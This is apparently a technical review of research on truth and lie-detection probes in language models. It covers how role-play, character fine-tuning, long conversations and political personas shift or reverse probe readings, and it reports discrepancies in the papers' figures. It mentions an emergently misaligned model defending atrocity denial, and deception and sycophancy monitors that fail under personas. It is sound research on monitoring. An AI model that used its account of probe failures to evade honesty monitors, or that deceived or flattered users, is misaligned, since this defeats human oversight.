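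The amount of training does not seem to explain the difference between role-play and emergent misalignment. The researchers trained a Llama model to play Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples (7,049) as the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended 3% of its claims and had a lift of +0.17, compared with 46% and +0.44 for the misaligned model. The +0.44 figure may be imprecise, because the main results give a lift of +0.28 for a Llama model trained on the same number of medical examples.

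### Lifts, levels and protection gaps

Sturgeon and colleagues also report protection gaps, which look much larger than the lifts. A protection gap compares the changes in the two kinds of false claim:

protection gap = (change for claims the character believed) − (change for claims the character rejected)

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.46 for in-context examples, +0.86 for prompting, +0.93 for fine-tuning and +0.56 for character training. These gaps are in the probe's raw units, which have no fixed relation to the distance from false to true. They are therefore not directly comparable to values on the lift scale, where +0.93 would be almost that whole distance.

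A gap can also be large when no claim moves towards true. At layer 30, fine-tuning lowered the raw score of believed claims by 0.07 and that of rejected claims by 1.67. The protection gap is therefore

−0.07 − (−1.67) = 1.60

When the model played a character, scores fell for every kind of claim, including true ones. They fell least for claims the character believed, which is why the researchers speak of protection.

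The gaps reverse order on the calibrated scale, with a probe retrained on each changed model. At layer 56, fine-tuning's gap goes from +0.93 to −0.029, and character training's from +0.56 to +0.201. The raw figures therefore don't show that fine-tuning affects beliefs more than character training does.

A calibrated score can be high even when the lift is small. After fine-tuning, the false claims that Llama's characters believed scored 0.43 on average, nearly halfway from false to true. The lift was only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before role-play. For Qwen, the average rose from about 0.32 to 0.36.

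The high starting score probably doesn't come from belief in the aether, because before the models took on a character, claims the characters would have rejected scored about the same as claims they would have accepted. The scale's zero point comes from statements in Marks and Tegmark's collection, such as those about cities and countries. Claims about historical science differ from these in wording and subject, and that alone could raise their scores. Only the 0.05 change can be an effect of the fine-tuning.

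### Discrepancies between the results and the appendices

The paper reports the +0.124 for character training on Llama as a lift in its main comparison but as a protection gap at layer 30 in a later passage. The lift and the gap would be equal only if the scores of rejected claims hadn't changed. The Qwen figure of +0.089 has the same problem, since an appendix defines it as a gap. Both numbers are probably gaps, and the Llama figure comes from a different layer than the +0.28 for emergent misalignment.

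The appendices contain enough figures for a fairer comparison at layer 56. For emergent misalignment, the nearest equivalent to a protection gap is the lift for the two atrocity subjects beyond that for factual controls:

| Training | Figure in the main comparison | Change at layer 56 beyond the control claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Character training | +0.124 | +0.20 |
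| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.27 |

The order is the same, but character training is now much closer to emergent misalignment than to fine-tuning. The comparison is still imperfect because the controls are false claims on similar topics for the characters but unrelated facts for emergent misalignment.

Another discrepancy is that the amount training rotates the truth direction doesn't match the proposed order of depth. Sturgeon and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the original probe and one retrained on the changed model, where lower similarity means more rotation. They report 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.97 for fine-tuning, and take the contrast as a sign that only emergent misalignment reshapes the model's view of the world. But the 0.58 comes from layer 56 and the 0.97 from layer 30. A figure caption gives 0.82 for fine-tuning at layer 56. It also gives 0.40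 for character training, which therefore rotated the direction more than emergent misalignment did.

Rotation does not explain the lift for emergent misalignment. Keeping the original probe and its scale raised Llama's lift on atrocity denial from +0.29 to +0.48. The result for character training depends more on the method. Its gap at layer 56 was +0.04 with the original probe and scale, and +0.39 with the original probe and a scale refitted to the trained model. The gap is positive in every version, but it varies too much to support a precise estimate.

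The most serious problem affects the results from layer 30, including the changes of −0.07 and −1.67 above. The researchers trained their probe on plain text but applied it to text in chat format, so they checked whether it could still separate known true and false statements there. It could at layer 56 of Llama, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. They give this as the reason for using layer 56, yet they also report several results from layer 30.

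The tests of in-context examples also used layer 30. In Llama, facts about the right character gave a gap of +0.88, facts about other characters +0.67, and general facts from an encyclopedia +0.33. Even if these results are taken at face value, about three quarters of the effect came from reading about any historical figure's life. In Qwen, where the chosen layer passed the chat-format check, only facts about the right character gave a positive gap.

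### Whether role-play is shallow

The behavioural tests and the probes both suggest that prompting and light fine-tuning leave a model's knowledge largely in place. If the two methods measure the same thing, a model should be more likely to defend claims that its probe scores as truer. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this on 1,800 claims from the fine-tuned characters. Within each character, the correlation between a claim's probe score and whether the model defended it was r = 0.21 on average. Models defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it.

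The link is real but weak. The truth score accounts for about 4% of the variation (r²) in whether a model defended a claim. This somewhat understates the link, because a correlation with a yes/no outcome can't normally reach 1. Using the change in score due to training reduces the correlation to 0.15, and among the claims given to the misaligned model there was no link within subjects (r = −0.05).

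These scores also come from layer 30. If the probe can't separate true from false in chat format at that layer, its scores must predict whether a model defends a claim for some other reason. That reason could well be plausibility. Some outdated beliefs still sound sensible, and a model may assign them a higher probability as text and also argue for them more easily. Plausibility is a weaker explanation for the smaller link with the change in score, because subtracting the earlier score removes much of each claim's original plausibility.

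Sturgeon and colleagues did rule out another explanation, that the truth probe simply detects what the character would say. A separate probe was 95% accurate at distinguishing claims that people of the time would have accepted from those they would have rejected, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). So the model represents whether people of the time would have accepted a claim largely separately from what the truth probe detects. The truth probe could still be detecting plausibility, because a claim can sound plausible today whether or not Darwin accepted it. A probe trained on likely and unlikely text, like Marks and Tegmark's, would test this more directly.

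Truth probes might also depend on who seems to be speaking. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) trained models on equations produced by simulated speakers. Probes that predicted whether an answer would be truthful worked better when the training data contained a recognisable group of truthful speakers. If large models learn truth in a similar way, a truth score partly reflects whether a claim sounds like something a reliable source would write. That could be why scores for all kinds of claims, including simple facts that are true in any period, fell when the model played a character.

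Even if the probes track plausibility, the evidence counts against the idea that prompting or 300 examples give a model Darwin's beliefs, because the claims did not become much more plausible to the model and it retracted most of them after one mild challenge. But this conclusion covers only light methods in two models, and results for other kinds of personas conflict.

It does not extend to character training, another way to make a model play a role. After this training, Llama defended most of its characters' false beliefs but only 13.5% of the matched claims they would have rejected. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, for all 15 characters. On the retrained probe, truths that the character's contemporaries rejected moved towards false, though the original probe did not confirm this. A model trained deeply enough to play a character such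 as Darwin may therefore start to lose track of which of the character's beliefs were false.

### Errors about what a character could know

Historical accuracy also requires a character not to know things they couldn't have known. A model playing Newton should correct a mistake about Newton's life and should be puzzled by a question about Python. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) test both behaviors in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* with RoleKE-Bench, a set of 990 questions covering nine characters, including Newton, Cleopatra, Socrates and Hermione Granger.

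The researchers used GPT-4o to turn Wikipedia text into 495 short memories, which three people checked. They then put two kinds of error into each memory. For example, Newton took his degree at Cambridge in August 1665. A question about whether he took it there in August 1663 contains a known-knowledge error, which Newton could have corrected. A question about whether he took it at Tsinghua, a university founded long after his death, contains an unknown-knowledge error, and a good answer expresses confusion or doubt.

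A plain denial isn't an adequate response to an unknown-knowledge error. A model playing Martin Luther King was asked whether he was the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. It said no and named King's real father, which was true, but it gave no sign that King could not have heard of Python.

None of the 21 models did well. Llama 3 70B did best on unknown-knowledge errors, with 65% of its answers judged correct. Most models did worse on known-knowledge errors, and GPT-4o caught 44% of them. The paper gives DeepSeek-R1 a higher average of 60%, but this can't be right, because its scores on the four types of memory range from 43% to 57%. Weighting those scores by the number of questions gives about 47%. The average for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, should likewise be about 43% instead of 56%.

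For GPT-3.5, adding passages from Wikipedia raised the score on known-knowledge errors from 24% to 47% but hardly affected the score on unknown-knowledge errors. Showing the model four example answers raised the unknown-knowledge score from 25% to 61% but hardly affected the known-knowledge score. Many failures on known-knowledge errors therefore seem to come from missing or unused facts, while failures on unknown-knowledge errors seem to have more to do with the kind of reply the model defaults to.

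Neither kind of failure shows what a model represents as true. A model that agrees Newton graduated in 1663 might never have learned the date, or might have learned it and still agreed with the user. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a two-dimensional plot of Llama 3 8B's final-layer activations, questions with known-knowledge errors overlapped with correct ones. They suggest that this similarity leads models to miss the errors. But a two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that a probe would find, and Mallen and colleagues' results suggest that middle layers would be better to probe. Training a truth probe on ordinary facts and applying it to both versions of each memory would help distinguish missing knowledge from agreement with the user despite that knowledge.

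## Checking whether readings drift with conversation and viewpoint

The tests of historical characters presented one claim at a time, but people who role-play with a chatbot often exchange dozens of messages. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth probe still works after such an exchange. They found that a probe could still read general facts correctly while its readings on the conversation's topic reversed.

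### Reading both answers to a question

The researchers worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They wrote sets of yes/no questions in which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Some were general, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?" Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

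They added each question to the end of a conversation twice, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No", and took the activation at that word. This gave them a score for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, whichever the model would have chosen itself. They summarised the scores as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the right answer to question q and a⁻ is the wrong one. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 0.5, the question adds −1.5. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

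As with the quirky models, a probe trained without any preceding conversation could be detecting the answer the model is about to give. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of every real answer, then showed it two example questions with wrong answers. After this prompt, the model answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly, and the probe's readings reversed. The readings of a probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed.

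For their main experiments, they therefore trained the probe on general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt and always labelled the answers by truth, so the expected answer no longer reliably predicted the label. They also chose a layer at which the probe still worked on held-out general questions during the conversation they were testing.

### Readings that reversed on one topic

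Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One, from earlier research, is about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some religious traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

General questions roughly kept their margin throughout both conversations. For questions about the topic, the margin became negative. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

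| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

Results on identity questions probably worsened in the chakra conversation because a model that has just called itself a god would contradict itself by saying that it is a language model.

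The chakra result is better evidence about truth than the consciousness result. The study treats a denial of conscious experience as the factual answer, but philosophers still dispute whether a language model could have such experience. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

A model can process its own words differently from words someone else inserted, so the replayed conversations might have been misleading. The researchers therefore repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, and changed the user's messages only where those replies required it. The readings reversed in much the same way.

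### Persuasion or role

A conversation could change the readings because its arguments persuade the model, or because the model takes on a role. To distinguish these explanations, Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemma with a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. If the arguments had persuaded Gemma, the readings should have settled on one side, so this result favours the role explanation.

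A correction also changed the readings quickly. The researchers added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. The readings on chakras then moved substantially back towards the right answers, though the margin did not become positive. The margin on general questions unexpectedly shrank, even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

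Stories changed the readings much less than conversations did. The user asked for a story and the model supplied one, so the text was clearly fiction. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the readings, and one about a language model, also called Gemma, that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more. This also suggests that speaking in a role matters more than reading about the same subject. But the tests used only two stories, and their wording and events differed from those of the conversations.

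### Smaller models, CCS and steering

The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change, perhaps because it is worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, so the researchers had no reliable starting point from which to measure a later reversal.

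CCS, which finds a direction without labels, was less dependable. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on general questions.

A conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. The researchers found a direction at the token just before the answer that predicted whether the correct answer was "yes". Pushing activations along it made the model more likely to answer "yes" to chakra questions when there was no conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. On consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation. This direction comes from a different token than the one the truth probe reads, so the experiment doesn't show that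 the truth readings affect the model's answers.

### Political viewpoints

A single sentence can change truth readings on contested subjects. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or conservative Republican. They tested eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and reported the most detail for Llama 3.1 8B.

They first measured how each persona changed the relations between concepts. They collected activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes, such as good–bad and liberal–conservative, from pairs of opposite words. With no persona, a word's positions on the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes were almost unrelated (r = 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were closer to "good" (r = 0.75), and under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good"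 (r = 0.79).

The eight models changed in similar ways. Their changes also correlated, at 0.64 on average, with the differences between two sets of word vectors that the researchers had trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. One sentence therefore seems to make a model relate concepts somewhat as texts from that political side do.

For the truth tests, GPT-5-mini wrote 9,192 uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, half of them true. One pair describes *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a science fiction film or as a romantic comedy. The researchers trained three kinds of probe with no persona:

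- an ordinary linear probe;
- a probe on eight features from a sparse autoencoder;
- a probe built from the activations for words such as "true", "accurate", "false" and "mistaken".

In Llama 3.1 8B, all three were 94% to 99% accurate on held-out statements with no persona. Accuracy on these statements stayed high under both personas, except that the sparse autoencoder probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one.

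The researchers then applied the same probes to 360 contested claims on 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. For claims that liberals usually endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three probes. Claims that conservatives usually endorse scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but the probes still rated many of them false. This matched the model's answers, since even under the conservative persona it rarely took positions such as denying climate change.

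The pattern was not universal. In the smallest Gemma model, the linear probe's scores for conservative claims moved significantly in the opposite direction.

These contested claims have no truth labels. The researchers grouped them by which side GPT-5-mini predicted would endorse each one. The scores therefore show that readings follow the persona, but not how often the persona makes a probe wrong. A probe that scores a false claim about election fraud as true under the conservative persona has made an error, but a disputed judgement about policy may have no correct reading to compare with the probe's.

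### Comparing these results with the historical characters

These findings appear to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' result that light fine-tuning on a character raised the truth scores of its false beliefs by only 0.05. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sharpen the conflict in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which tested 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes that the Sun orbits the Earth. They collected each model's truthful answers as an ordinary assistant and its false answers as the character, then placed both sets of answers after the character's prompt.

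Their own probe ranked the truthful answers above the false ones with an average AUROC of 0.976 in Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the historical study. It also scored at least 0.900 in Gemma 3 27B, the model whose readings reversed in the chakra conversation. The choice of model therefore can't explain the whole conflict. The four studies differ in several other ways:

| Study | Token the probe reads | Text before it | Claims | Measure | Result |
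|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Last token of a statement in the user's message | A character prompt, after light fine-tuning | False beliefs of the character's time | Change in the score of false claims | +0.05 |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | A one-sentence political persona | Contested political claims | Probability of "true" | Follows the persona |
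| Lampinen and colleagues | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply | A conversation of several turns | Claims about the conversation's topic | Score of right answers minus score of wrong ones | Reverses |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | End of the model's reply | A short character prompt | Facts the character denies | AUROC for right answers over wrong ones | Right answers still rank higher |

A probe's reading may depend on which token it is taken from. At the end of a statement in the user's message, the model has processed the claim but is not yet about to reply. At the last token of the prompt, it is preparing its first word, so a probe there could detect that the character is about to agree. Kozlowski and colleagues provide some evidence that position matters. When they averaged activations over all the tokens after the persona prompt, the two personas' concept axes differed about half as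 much as they did at the last token.

However, that comparison did not involve truth probes, and position doesn't explain everything. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the claims into the model's reply hardly changed their results. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe reads the end of the reply, after the character has spoken, and still ranked the right answers higher.

Some facts may be easier to shift than others. Gemma answered only 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation began, and training texts disagree about contested political claims. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly and consistently, so the facts that did not shift may simply have been the ones the models knew best.

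**Context length.** Readings can change without a long conversation. Opposite day reversed the readings of a simple probe within three turns, and the political personas took one sentence. Length could still add to the effect. Unlike a short persona prompt, a conversation also contains sentences that support the character's claims, and relevant premises can raise a truth score without any role-play.

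Looking only at how much a false claim's score rises can miss a reversal, in which the false claim ends up scoring above a true one. Suppose a true claim has a calibrated score of 0.90 and a false one 0.30, and role-play changes these to 0.30 and 0.35. The false claim's score rises by only 0.05, but the true claim's margin over it goes from 0.60 to −0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether scores fell for modern truths that their characters would have rejected. They found no significant fall after prompting, in-context examples or light fine-tuning, so a hidden reversal is unlikely in their data.

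The format of the training text may also matter. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe that, like the one in the historical study, was trained on plain statements. Its AUROC was 0.607 when right and wrong answers followed the same character prompt. A version trained on the same statements in chat format, and read at the end of the reply, reached 0.885. But they read the plain-text probe at layer 18, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that their own probe worked in chat format only at much deeper layers. The low figure may reflect the layer more than the format.

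### An experiment to separate the explanations

No study has varied these factors one at a time on the same claims, so their separate effects are untested. Gemma 3 27B would be a good model for such an experiment, since both the reversed and the stable readings have come from it. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write matched true and false claims about general facts and about the topic of a conversation. Before any role-play, sample the model's answers several times to sort the topic claims into well-known and poorly known facts.
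2. Place each claim after a short character prompt, after a conversation in which the model plays that character, after a story containing the same sentences, and after an unrelated conversation of equal length. Include a condition with no preceding text, and cut the conversations off at several lengths.
3. Follow the claim with a question about whether it is true, then insert "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another. A single text then provides readings at the end of the claim, the end of the prompt, the answer and the end of the reply. Later words can't affect earlier activations, so the readings don't contaminate one another.
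4. Train a separate probe for each position on general facts in chat format, and fix its layer before looking at the topic claims.
5. Calculate the lift, the margin and the AUROC from the same scores, and record what the model answers when nobody inserts a reply.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Token position | Readings at the end of the claim stay stable while later readings in the same text reverse. |
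| Content | Poorly known facts reverse and well-known facts do not, at the same position and conversation length. |
| Context length | Readings change more as the conversation grows, including when it is unrelated to the claim. |
| Playing a role | The conversation reverses the readings and the story with the same sentences does not. |
| Measure | The margin or the AUROC shows a reversal that the lift misses. |

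More than one of these could be true. If the topic readings do reverse, a researcher could check whether another direction still works. They would use activations from the conversation to train a new probe on general facts and half the topic facts, then test it on the other half. If one direction worked for both kinds of facts, the activations would still contain a shared truth signal that the original probe had missed. If no such probe worked, the model might be representing the topic differently from everything else.

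*Not One Belief* (2026) uses part of this design. It fits a probe to the model's first answer, then applies the same probe, unchanged, to the same questions after the user's second message. It controls the wording of that message to help separate the effect of being challenged from the effect of seeing a particular answer in the text.

### Training probes across contexts

One remedy is to train a probe on texts in which truth conflicts with other features the probe might detect. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions. In one of their tests, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction. The chat-format probe trained on plain facts usually ranked the wrong answer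 higher (AUROC 0.105).

They then added training examples in which the system prompt requires a false answer. In one, the model is told to always answer "No" and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted both answers and labelled "Yes" as true. This raised the AUROC to 1.000 on the bracket test and from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters. The bracket result is unsurprising, because the new examples set truth against obedience in the same way as the bracket test. The improvement on the characters is better evidence, since none of them appeared in the training data.

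The probe still did worse on fictional characters than on others. Its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.914, even when each answer followed its original prompt. A probe can also pass tests for known shortcuts and still fail elsewhere. In Gemma 4 31B, an older probe that relies on asking the model whether it has just lied was nearly perfect on all three of the study's shortcut tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 on answers placed after the same character prompt.

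There is also no evidence that this remedy works in long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples in their probe's training, which are very similar to these forced false answers, and the probe still reversed. Von Klinski and colleagues tested their probe only on single replies. They have already trained it for the same Gemma model, so applying it to the chakra conversation would be a simple next step.

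Anyone monitoring a conversation also needs control questions about the subject under discussion, with answers the researcher already knows. In both the chakra conversation and the political tests, readings on general facts stayed mostly accurate while readings on the sensitive subject changed. Checking only that a probe still recognises general facts, such as those about sound in space, would therefore give false reassurance.

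### Persona coordinates

The persona coordinates of Mahadik and Skapars are a different kind of remedy. For deception, they had a model answer ten questions as eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and an archivist. They also included the default assistant. They averaged the activations over each character's replies to get a vector v_p, then subtracted the average vector of all the characters:

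ṽ_p = v_p − v̄

Next, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If u_k is the k-th direction and z is the average activation of a new reply, the reply's k-th coordinate is z · u_k. They kept the first three coordinates and trained a logistic regression probe on them. Reducing thousands of numbers to three leaves the probe fewer ways to fit quirks of one dataset.

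The first direction cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, with the default assistant close to the honest group. It also worked as a classifier on new datasets without further training, although its accuracy varied. The researchers repeated the procedure with flattering and blunt characters to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Across five datasets for each behaviour, the coordinates improved transfer most where ordinary probes had transferred badly. When training and test examples came from the same dataset, the coordinates sometimes made performance worse. Coordinates from all the characters combined also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. Some test sets were small, with as few as 22 examples, so individual gains are uncertain.

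The results provide little evidence about whether the method would prevent drift in truth readings. The datasets label replies as deceptive or sycophantic instead of labelling claims as true or false, and the study does not track one claim through a changing conversation. The persona coordinates also describe the speaker more than the claim, so someone who sincerely says that the Earth is flat could look honest on them. For factual claims, the coordinates might be more useful as a warning that the model has taken on a new role and that the truth probe needs rechecking on the current topic.
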